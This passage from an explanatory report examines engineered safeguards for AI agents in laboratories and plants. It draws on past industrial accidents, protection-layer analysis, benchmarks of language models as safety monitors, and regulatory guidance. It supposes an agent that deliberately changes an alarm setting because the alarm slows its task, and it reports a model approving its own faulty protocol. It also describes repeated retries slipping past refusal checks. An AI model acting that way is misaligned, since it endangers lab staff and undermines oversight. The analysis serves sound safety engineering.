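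The reactor's pressure relief was also inadequate. Its rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure, was set at 400 psi (about 28 bar). Tests on the mixture showed two heat-releasing reactions: the intended one at about 177 °C and a much more violent one above 199 °C. Operators normally started the cooling at about 182 °C, only 17 °C below the second reaction. In a sealed test, the second reaction heated the mixture by about 22 °C per second. At that rate, the temperature would rise by about 65 °C during a three-second call to a language model.

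A separate standby water supply would have maintained cooling if a supply valve had failed or a pipe had been blocked. It would not have cleared scale from the jacket or corrected a faulty temperature reading. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that a rupture disk set at 75 psi would probably have vented the first reaction in time to prevent the second. A disk set at 400 psi would probably have opened too late, whatever its size. Early venting would still have ruined the batch and released hot vapor.

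Better monitoring alone would probably not have saved the reactor, because the operator already knew about the cooling problem. An earlier warning, combined with a rule to evacuate, might have saved lives. Two of the dead were in a control room 50 feet from the reactor, and two others were leaving the area. One owner had motioned employees to get away, but he expected a fire, not an explosion.

None of these safeguards would have corrected the root cause the investigators identified, which was that T2 didn't recognize the hazard. One of the owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor, which occasionally needed heating but never cooling. The tests never went above 193 °C, 6 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. Three of the first ten full-size batches heated up unexpectedly, but T2 adjusted the recipe and carried on, and later made the batches a third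 larger. A self-driving laboratory could easily repeat this mistake. Small vessels lose heat quickly for their volume, so thousands of uneventful small reactions may reveal little about how a large one behaves.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam or use a far more intense one to produce X-rays. Feitelson's lecture on the paper, which has the same title, traces the overdoses to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. These errors appear only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed, so ordinary testing can easily miss them.

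According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), the Therac-25 relied on its computer alone for safety and had no hardware interlock, a separate circuit that could catch software errors. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that played a part in deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The two machines differed in other ways, but accidents rarely offer such a close comparison.

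In February 1987 the manufacturer announced changes that included a circuit to detect unsafe radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse, faster than any operator could react. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. If every machine had included this circuit from the start, it would probably have prevented the massive overdoses, whatever the error in the code. But the code would still have been faulty, one bad pulse could still have reached the patient, and the circuit would not have protected patients from receiving too little radiation.

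A working interlock can hide the error that triggered it. Staff may see only an interrupted treatment, restart the machine and never learn how close they came to an accident. Operators therefore need to investigate every time an interlock acts.

An AI agent's errors may differ from those in the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents involve mistakes in the software's requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought to include, rather than in the code. A hardware interlock can help with both kinds of mistake, but only if its designers anticipated the hazard and chose something relevant to measure. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that information about the development of the Therac-25's software is incomplete because nobody officially investigated the accidents. This limits the evidence about how its developers missed the danger.

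Hardware safeguards can also become less independent of software over time. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A laboratory has this problem if its emergency stop button only sends a message to the computer that runs the agent, because a crash of that computer could also disable the button.

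## How many independent safeguards does a hazard need?

Chemical engineers would not count an emergency stop, a set of command checks and a monitoring program as three safeguards if one computer ran them all. They usually count safeguards using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, developed it in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow. Engineers use it to estimate how often an accident would happen with the existing safeguards and how much more protection the plant needs.

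### The calculation

A LOPA covers one scenario, such as a fuel tank that overflows and explodes. It has four steps:

1. Engineers list everything that could start the scenario and estimate how many times a year each cause occurs.
2. They multiply each frequency by the chance that the other conditions for harm are present, such as a source of ignition.
3. They multiply again by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent protection layer. The PFD is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it.
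4. They add up the results for all the causes and compare the total with a tolerable frequency.

In symbols:

*F* = Σ (*f* × *P* × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …)

*F* is the yearly frequency of the accident, *f* is the frequency of one cause, *P* is the chance that the other conditions are present, and Σ means adding up the results for every cause.

An independent protection layer works regardless of which fault started the problem or what the other safeguards do. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by the British regulator HSE with industry and trade unions, also requires a layer to be effective and auditable. An effective layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the person who responds and the valve that person closes. A layer is auditable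 only if tests can show whether its performance has declined.

The tolerable frequency depends on how many people the accident could kill. In HSE's guidance, the risk from one scenario is "broadly acceptable" if it would kill one person less than once in 100,000 years, 2 to 10 people less than once in a million years, or 11 to 50 people less than once in 10 million years. Above those frequencies, companies have to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

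### A gasoline tank

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an example for HSE. Ships fill a gasoline tank 50 times a year. Each filling takes 24 hours, so the tank is filling for 13.7% of the year. There are three safeguards: an alarm on the tank's own gauge, a second operator who checks the level by separate means, and an automatic trip with its own sensor. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1.

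| Cause | Times a year | Tank is filling | Ignition and calm weather | Alarm fails | Operator check fails | Trip fails | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Staff open the route to the wrong tank | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
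| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.02 | 0.137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | | | | | 21.9 |

The yearly frequency of each human error is the number of fillings a year multiplied by the chance of that error per filling. Staff choose the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, so with 50 fillings a year this happens 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year. The figure of 0.024 is an 80% chance of ignition multiplied by a 3% chance of weather calm enough for a large vapor cloud to form.

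The alarm doesn't count as an independent safeguard when the gauge sticks, because it depends on that gauge. It doesn't count when the valve is faulty either, presumably because the operator would respond to the alarm by trying to close the same valve.

The target is 0.1 explosions per million years, because people outside the site could die. The total is 219 times that target. The plant therefore needs either another safeguard that fails at most once in about 219 demands or three more like the ones it has, provided that all of them are independent.

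Chambers mainly argues that analysts have to add up the frequencies of all the causes. An analyst who considered only the worst cause would find 6 explosions per million years and ask for a safeguard that fails at most once in 60 demands. The figures are typical of studies Chambers reviewed over 20 years but are not endorsed for use at other plants.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, grade safety functions by reliability. The ranges below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and, for the hourly rates, a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics.

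| Safety integrity level (SIL) | PFD, if demands are rare | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

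Chambers's tank needs a SIL 2 safeguard, but the worst cause alone would have suggested SIL 1. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the third part of IEC 61511, describes ways to choose a level but doesn't prescribe one for any particular application.

The ordinary control system gets much less credit. Unless a company designs and manages it to IEC 61511, analysts can't assume that it has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if its record looks better. If an alarm or control function in that system serves as a protection layer, analysts can't assume a PFD below 0.1 for it. They can count at most two such functions, and only one if a fault in the control system started the problem. HSE explains that small hardware and software changes to ordinary control systems may not get as rigorous a review as changes to safety systems.

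The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that adjusts temperatures and flows, because it does the job of ordinary control. Its developer may also replace the underlying model several times a year, and a good record with the old model would be weak evidence about the new one.

### When two safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several components. The cause could be a fault in a shared sensor or power supply, a design error, corrosion, or a technician who makes the same mistake on every device. Engineers often describe it with β, the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause.

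Even a small β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, makes two safeguards much more likely to fail together. If two shutdown valves each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If 5% of the failures have a shared cause, both fail on roughly one demand in 1,700, and at 12%, about one in 780. Adding a third identical valve would barely help, because the shared cause would probably disable it too.

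β seems to be higher in practice than engineers had assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Its estimates of β ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5–7% in an earlier handbook. The rates varied a lot between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment. The paper concluded that earlier reliability predictions for duplicated equipment may have been too optimistic.

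A worked example from The 61508 Association has two valves, either of which can stop the flow. It assumes that 10% of each valve's failures come from causes that affect both valves (a β of 10%). These shared causes account for about 90% of the probability that both fail. The whole system, which also includes three pressure sensors, has a calculated risk reduction factor of 777. This falls to 295 when the calculation allows for tests that miss some hidden faults and for more shared failures among the sensors.

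Safeguards that rely on people can also fail together. HSE warns that having a second operator check the first operator's work often reduces risk less than managers expect. The checker may trust an experienced colleague, or may confirm that a valve is closed without noticing that it is the wrong valve. The first operator may also take less care, knowing that someone will check. HSE wants analysts to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed, and to claim no benefit if they can't. In an earlier edition of the guidance, HSE gave an example with two separate alarms and acknowledged that one major distraction could defeat both, because operators had to respond to each.

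### Buncefield

Before dawn on December 11, 2005, a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, causing a huge explosion. It injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the nearby industrial area was quiet so early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators responsible for major accident hazards.

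The tank had a gauge, which staff used to monitor filling, and an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck while gasoline was still flowing in. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on the same reading, so none sounded. The level then passed the high-level switch, which also failed. Gasoline began to spill from the roof vents by 5:37 am, and more than 250,000 liters had escaped when the vapor exploded at about 6:01.

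The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after testing. The manufacturer had not made this clear to the installer or the depot. The installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without the padlock, periodic tests could leave the switch inoperable.

The gauge and the switch had separate sensors and failed for different technical reasons, but they depended on the same organizations. One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since late August, and nobody had found out why. Staff often freed it and carried on, and the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck. The regulators point out that the unreliable gauge and the inoperable switch each made the depot more dependent on the other, but management never examined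 the two problems together.

A LOPA based on typical figures would have missed most of this. Fourteen failures in just over three months is a rate of about 50 a year, or 500 times the rate in Chambers's example. Many of those failures may have been harmless, but the difference is still very large. The switch's true PFD on the night was 1. Staff also routinely used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, which made the alarms part of normal control instead of a separate layer. The emergency stop button on the control room screen had never been connected to anything, and several supervisors didn't know.

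HSE recommended LOPA for fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion. In companies' early studies, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found optimistic estimates of human error, operators counted twice, data unsupported by the site's own experience, and no allowance for common-cause failure. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs over the accident, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

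### Applying the method to AI agents

The rule about independence applies to AI agents with little change. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that if the failures of ten AI safety techniques are perfectly correlated, using all ten gives no more protection than using one. One problem that recent experiments have identified, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), is "correlation failure" among agents built on the same model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents' actions lawful, responds to this risk by spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organizations.

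Safeguards that use the same information can miss the same errors, even if they run on different models. Suppose a laboratory has a compatibility check, a digital twin and a reviewing model, and each catches 90% of an agent's errors. If their failures are independent, one error in 1,000 gets through. But if 2% of the errors come from mislabeled bottles and all three safeguards rely on the inventory record, at least 20 in 1,000 get through. A sensor that identifies the liquid would help more than a fourth safeguard that relies on the record.

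LOPA's frequencies are harder to apply to agents. LOPA treats failures as chance events with rates that engineers can estimate. They estimate how often people will make errors by multiplying the number of tasks by the error rate per task, and a laboratory could do the same for an agent. But an agent's error rate can change abruptly when its work changes. If an agent makes an error in 1 in 1,000 routine tasks and 1 in 10 unfamiliar ones, its overall error rate is about 0.3% when 2% of its tasks are unfamiliar and about 5% when half are, although the agent itself hasn't changed. The mix of tasks could easily shift this much when a self-driving laboratory moves on to a new kind of experiment.

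Agents can also make demands on a safeguard much more often. If a plant needs a safeguard once a decade and it fails on one demand in 100, it would let an accident through about once in 1,000 years. With one demand a day, it would fail roughly every 100 days. The Toronto agent's 12 refusals in under an hour show how quickly an agent can generate demands, though none involved a dangerous request. For safeguards that face frequent demands, the standards use hourly failure rates, which a safeguard with a good PFD may not meet.

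A bigger difference is that an agent chooses its actions. A corroded valve doesn't respond when an interlock stops the process, but an agent that receives a refusal usually revises its plan and tries again. If a check catches nine in ten unsafe commands and the agent tries ten different unsafe commands, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, assuming the check's errors are independent. The PFD of such a check therefore depends partly on how the agent responds to it. An agent can keep trying without any bad intention, and repeated attempts can be useful, as they were when agents corrected faulty protocols.

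*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) is one attempt to adapt this kind of analysis to AI agents. It describes an agent's failure as a path through seven layers, from the mission and human oversight down to physical equipment, so that analysts can compare a warehouse robot with a banking assistant. At each layer, the failure can be a corruption, a delay, an omission, a replay or an abuse of the connections between parts. The framework helps analysts find where an agent could fail, but they still need evidence for the failure rates.

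The estimates for simple physical safeguards are probably the most reliable part of the analysis. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whether a broken pump, a careless operator or an agent's bad plan raised the pressure. Engineers still have to size the valve for the worst pressure rise the agent could cause, which may exceed anything in the plant's history, and keep the agent from affecting the valve's maintenance or test records.

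### Deliberate causes

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is poorly suited to deliberate acts. An attacker can choose the worst moment and disable several layers at once, so multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is meaningless. Standards therefore handle deliberate causes mainly through a separate security assessment. IEC 61511 has required one for safety instrumented systems since its 2016 edition, covering threats to the system, its vulnerabilities and the possible consequences. IEC 62443, a related series on the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation instead of by a failure rate.

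Access control is a large part of this. If a company wants credit for more than one function of its ordinary control system, HSE expects virus protection and formal procedures that let only trained and competent people change the programming. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change any setting in the gauge system, including the alarm levels, though the COMAH Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

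An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either kind of assessment. The laboratory gave it access, so it isn't an intruder, but it might deliberately change an alarm setting because the alarm was delaying its task. Access controls work whatever the motive, but an agent needs permission to change some settings to do its job, and access controls can't prevent it from choosing harmful values for those.

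## Can a language model serve as a safeguard?

A laboratory agent can propose more steps than anyone has time to read, so one option is to have a second language model check them. This model could review a plan before it runs, watch the laboratory through cameras, or decide by itself when to stop the equipment. Reviewing a plan is the easiest of these jobs because the plan names most of the relevant substances and actions, and the model can finish its review before anything runs. When watching through cameras, the model has to pick out the hazard from many harmless objects. To stop a process, it also has to do this before the damage happens.

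Two results from earlier sections are discouraging even for using language models to review plans. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the smallest model did slightly worse with a language-model judge than with no check, and at Argonne, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved its own faulty protocol. Both tests were small. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, provide more evidence.

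### Hazards in writing

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with pictures, based on the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. It also has 404 realistic scenarios, such as students heating ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates, with 3,128 open-ended tasks in which a model had to list the hazards or predict the consequences of an action.

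The models did much better on multiple-choice questions than at listing hazards themselves. GPT-4o got 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions right, but the best score for listing the hazards in a scenario was 68%, from GPT-4o-mini. Predicting consequences was easier, with a top score of 86% from DeepSeek-R1. The models averaged 70% on a scenario's most common hazards but only 53% on problems that improper operation could cause. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reviewing an agent, since a badly planned step is a form of improper operation.

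GPT-4o-mini ranked first partly because it wrote longer lists of hazards, which gave it more chances to match the correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored higher. A model that lists every possible hazard will do well on a test that doesn't limit the length of the list, but a busy chemist may not read the whole list.

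The models also tended to focus on one dramatic hazard and neglect others. Some errors came from plausible but faulty reasoning. One question asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both are toxic to the liver, but their effects only add up. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents.

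Extra training on safety questions substantially improved the smaller models. Letting models look up reference material often made them worse, and ChemCrow, a specialized chemistry agent, gave inconsistent gains.

These scores are out of date, because the newest models in the study are from early 2025 and current ones are far better at chemistry. The weakness on open-ended questions may have lasted longer, since it also appears in a later benchmark that used robots' cameras.

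### Hazards on camera

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Its 164 tasks range from grasping a single object to carrying out procedures across several parts of the laboratory. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In an open-ended part, they had to list what was unsafe, explain what could go wrong and write a plan for the robot.

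The right plan depended on the risk. The robot could carry on with a harmless task, but it had to check its work if the risk was low, stop and alert a person if it was moderate, and refuse if it was high. The table shows results for some of the more than 30 models tested. "Serious hazards" are those for which the robot should have stopped or refused.

| | Multiple-choice score (%) | Serious hazards underestimated (%) | Plan score from an AI judge | Plans that matched the experts' (%) |
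|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 5.5 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 22.9 | 73.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 32.9 | 86.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 26.5 | 82.3 | 41.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 45.7 | 79.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 28.6 | 78.4 | 32.9 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (32B), a robotics model | 74.1 | 50.0 | 71.8 | 31.1 |

Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to safety. o3 scored highest but underestimated nearly half of the serious hazards. Gemini 3 Pro underestimated the fewest, at 23%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 70 such tasks, so Gemini 3 Pro's true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 34%, and its lead over GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. Even 15% is worse than one miss in ten, the best performance that engineers may assume for an alarm in an ordinary control system.

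The comparison with people may be a little unfair to the models. People trained in the field also wrote the reference answers, so other trained people would tend to agree with them. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The last two columns help show whether one model can judge another's plan. GPT-4o, the judge, gave GPT-5.2's plans almost the same score as the people's plans, but only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched what the experts would have done, compared with 85% of the people's. Some of the plans that didn't match may have been good ones that the experts hadn't thought of. Sun and colleagues still concluded that AI judges are too optimistic and can miss subtle safety violations, which is why they added the comparison with experts. GPT-4o was already an old model in March 2026, so a current one might well be a stricter judge.

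Many of the errors began with perception. The models focused mostly on opaque, high-contrast objects and often missed transparent glassware, a serious problem in a chemistry laboratory. Models that were better at spotting unsafe objects and conditions were also better at judging serious risks. Sharper images helped, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful than distant views for judging fine details. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, removing the written safety rules from the instructions made performance substantially worse. A laboratory can include such rules, and often improve its cameras, without waiting for a better model.

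The newest models here, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. AI companies have since released much stronger ones, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Watching a working laboratory

Both benchmarks ask a model about a particular scene, whereas a real monitor has to keep watching when nothing is wrong and notice when something changes. Chemist Eye, a camera system built by Munguia-Galeano and colleagues, comes closer to doing this. They tested it in simulation using data from a University of Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. It scored 88% for spotting possible hazards and 95% for deciding what to do about them.

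The language model does only part of this work. An infrared camera measures the temperature at chosen places, such as a hot plate, and a fixed threshold, 55 °C in the tests, triggers the fire response. A separate image-recognition program finds the people in each picture. The model then judges whether a person is wearing a lab coat or may have collapsed. If there is a problem, it also uses a map of the laboratory to choose where the robots should go.

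Choosing the robots' destinations is a good use of a model's flexibility. Ordinary smoke and heat detectors don't show where a fire is, and a robot ordered to return to a fixed "safe" parking place could drive through the flames. But a wrong choice by the model could also send a robot into the fire, and at 95% accuracy, about one decision in 20 is wrong. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues used small models that run on local computers, so larger models might do better.

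Noticing a hazard is useful only if there is still time to respond. Neither LabSafety Bench nor LABSHIELD scores how quickly a model answers. Vyas and colleagues measured response times of just under a minute, which could be fast enough to get help for someone who has collapsed, but not to stop a pipette. A camera also can't see inside a steel reactor, so it would probably have missed the cooling problem at T2 Laboratories.

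### Judging the chemistry beforehand

A model has more time to assess the chemistry before anyone mixes the reagents. According to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, ChemCrow had to check safety information before proceeding with a task, and it stopped if it judged the proposed reaction dangerous. Some of its safety rules were fixed in code, and others were written instructions to the model. Because ChemCrow reviewed its own plans, a gap in its knowledge could affect both the plan and the review.

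El Agente Seguro (Spanish for "the safe agent") is a separate agent for chemical safety. Kang, Leong and colleagues described it in a June 2026 preprint, according to the reference list of *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on a related agent that sets up and supervises series of experiments.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding an agent, El Agente Seguro, to their Toronto system, which didn't assess the chemistry. Before a researcher approves the campaign limits, the model has time to look up data and the researcher has time to disagree. The Toronto campaign did not include this step, so it doesn't show how well the combination works. Liu and colleagues also want to know whether their existing safeguards would still work if the agent's decisions started new reactions and not just new measurements.

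The most informative results for judging the agent as a safeguard would be how many hazardous plans it passes and how many harmless ones it flags. The test would need to include reactions that the agent's developers hadn't chosen. General models did relatively badly on the chemistry scenarios in LabSafety Bench, which is a good reason to build a specialized agent but also a reason to test it thoroughly.

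The explosion at T2, whose owners hadn't recognized the hazard, suggests how valuable such a review could be. A reviewer could have helped, even without predicting the explosion, by asking what would happen if the cooling failed and the mixture got hotter than in any test. A language model can generate that question for every new recipe at almost no cost. At T2, someone would still have had to take the question seriously and pay for the tests.

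### What CISA and its partners advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the document on December 3, 2025, with eight other government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

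The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, such as dams and water treatment plants, but the reasoning applies equally well to a laboratory with heated reactors and robot arms.

The agencies accept some AI near equipment. They mention small predictive models that run inside a local controller and detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. They expect language models to work mainly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back. Such a design would suit a monitor, which needs to read data but not send commands.

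If an AI influences control directly, CISA and its partners want human intervention points, which are moments when a person can step in before the AI continues. They warn that problems can otherwise escalate before operators notice them. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger an intervention point. For example, an AI might be allowed to adjust a reactor's coolant flow until two thermometers disagree by more than 3 °C, after which an operator has to decide what happens next. Intervention points work only if the process can safely wait for a person, or if an automatic safeguard protects it during the delay.

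CISA and its partners also want operators to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, such as a minimum level of AI performance. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Google's data-center system had a similar arrangement. The agencies don't suggest numerical thresholds, which would depend on the equipment. An operator can set a sensible threshold only after measuring how the AI normally performs.

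Manual control is a weaker fallback if nobody has practiced it. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

What counts as a safety decision isn't always obvious. A model that tells a technician about a possible leak is probably giving advice, while one that closes a valve because of the leak is making a safety decision. Chemist Eye does both, since it warns people about missing lab coats and chooses where robots go during a fire. Choosing where the robots go seems to be the kind of function the agencies advise against, although leaving them where they are could sometimes be worse.

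### What the standards cover

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been less categorical. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions, which are the actions equipment takes to prevent or limit harm:

- **AI inside the safety function.** A model might analyze camera images and trip a shutdown valve.
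- **A conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment.** An interlock might stop a heater whatever an agent requests.
- **AI as a tool for designing the safety function.** A model might draft the logic of an interlock, which engineers then test.

Most of the safeguards in earlier sections are conventional ones around an agent, which engineers can verify separately.

Using AI as a design tool also avoids many of the problems with language models, because the finished safeguard doesn't need to contain one. Claude helped write QuEra's laser script, which runs without a model. The script was not a safety function, but it shows how this can work. It could still fail to account for a hazard that Claude overlooked, but it would behave the same way each time it ran.

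Putting the AI inside the safety function requires the most evidence. TR 5469 divides the work into creating the model, validating it and running it, and gives guidance on deriving acceptance criteria. This is hard to apply to a large commercial language model because the laboratory usually didn't create the model, may know little about its training data and would have to validate it again whenever the supplier changed it.

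TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440, that does set requirements. They registered its three parts as new projects on May 6, 2024. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* contains the requirements and was still in development in January 2025. The other two parts contain guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification keeps the same three uses of AI and also considers how security threats can affect safety. A laboratory that wants to rely on it should check with ISO which parts are now in force.

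In 2025, CISA and its partners found that international technical standards for AI dealt mainly with ordinary information technology. They also cautioned that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. Without agreed requirements, a supplier and a customer can disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### Extra warnings without credit

A language model can make a laboratory safer even if it never makes a safety decision. It can monitor every camera continuously, including overnight, and point out hazards that no sensor or interlock covers, such as an unlabeled bottle or a beaker near the edge of a bench.

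A language model's warnings can reduce the actual risk even if engineers give the model no credit as a protection layer. Suppose an interlock fails on one demand in 100. Warnings that lead someone to prevent the resulting accident half the time would halve the number of accidents, provided the model and the interlock don't tend to fail together. Engineers would still design the plant as if the model weren't there, so an unreliable model wouldn't leave it with too few safeguards.

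This argument is convincing as long as the model only adds protection. If it can also silence an alarm, reset an interlock or approve a command that another check has refused, its mistakes can remove existing protection. Letting it stop equipment is less risky, but turning off the stirrer helped to cause the accident at Seveso, so the model would need to identify the safe way to stop each process. Alerting a person to check is usually the safest action.

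False alarms are the main drawback. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms an AI raises with the number of real problems it catches. When real problems are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. A model that checks one camera image a minute and wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of them will produce about 430 false alarms in a 30-day month. If one real hazard occurs in that time, the person on duty will almost certainly have stopped checking the alarms by then.

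The LABSHIELD results suggest that false alarms are a realistic concern. GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe objects and conditions on the experts' lists, but more than half of the ones it named weren't on those lists. Some of these may have been minor hazards that the experts left out. A laboratory could reduce alarms by requiring the model to see the same problem in several images or by checking another sensor for confirmation, though both would delay some real warnings. Matching the warning to the danger also helps. Chemist Eye plays a spoken reminder when someone isn't wearing a lab coat but sends a message to other staff when someone may have collapsed.

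A good monitor creates the opposite problem, because people come to depend on it. CISA and its partners warn that operators may miss critical information if the AI misses it. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 30% had at least moderate trust in a language model's suggestions, even though the models were much weaker than today's. A camera monitor could become part of the normal routine, as the tank alarms did at Buncefield. If a chemist leaves a heated reaction unattended only because a model is monitoring it, the model has become a protection layer, and the laboratory needs the same evidence for it as for any other layer.

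## When should a person approve an action, and how well does approval work?

At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California, operators have to give permission before an AI agent can change anything on the machine. The accelerator supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption of the beam wastes at least half an hour, and possibly several hours.

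*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there that is useful for comparing kinds of approval. A user asked the agent to measure how the beam's size changes with the gap in each undulator, a row of magnets that makes the beam give off light. The agent had to look up each undulator's largest and smallest gaps over the last three days, then move it from one to the other and back. It had to sample the range at 30 points, waiting five seconds at each and then taking five measurements over about a second. If that means 30 stops in each direction, every undulator needs 60 new setpoints, about six seconds apart.

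A person could approve each command, the whole plan or a set of limits. The decision times below are rough estimates for this experiment.

| What the person approves | What the person sees | Time to decide | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command | One undulator and its next gap | A few seconds, 60 times per undulator | Very little, if the command runs at once |
| The whole plan | The steps, their order and what each one needs | Minutes, once | The state of the machine, and any values the agent works out along the way |
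| Limits | The permitted undulators, gaps and number of moves | Minutes or longer, before the work starts | Everything the agent chooses within the limits |

Approving each command gives the person the most recent information but the least context. The 37th gap setting looks much like the 36th, and a person can't tell from either whether the experiment makes sense. Sixty approvals per undulator would also slow the scan badly.

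A plan shows the purpose of each step, so a person can notice that one is missing or in the wrong place. But the agent calculates the largest and smallest gaps only after it has written the plan, so a person reviewing the plan can't catch an error in that calculation. A limit on the gap could catch the error if the result fell outside the safe range. Limits, like those of the Toronto campaign, still allow the agent to make poor choices within them, so it makes sense to combine them with approval of a plan.

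### Osprey

The agent at the Advanced Light Source runs on Osprey, software for AI agents that work where mistakes are expensive. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) point out in *Osprey* that an agent that decides one step at a time leaves few natural points for a person to intervene before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey therefore makes the agent write a complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Editing a step is trusted editing by a person, which has an advantage over automatic correction because the person can consider the purpose of the experiment.

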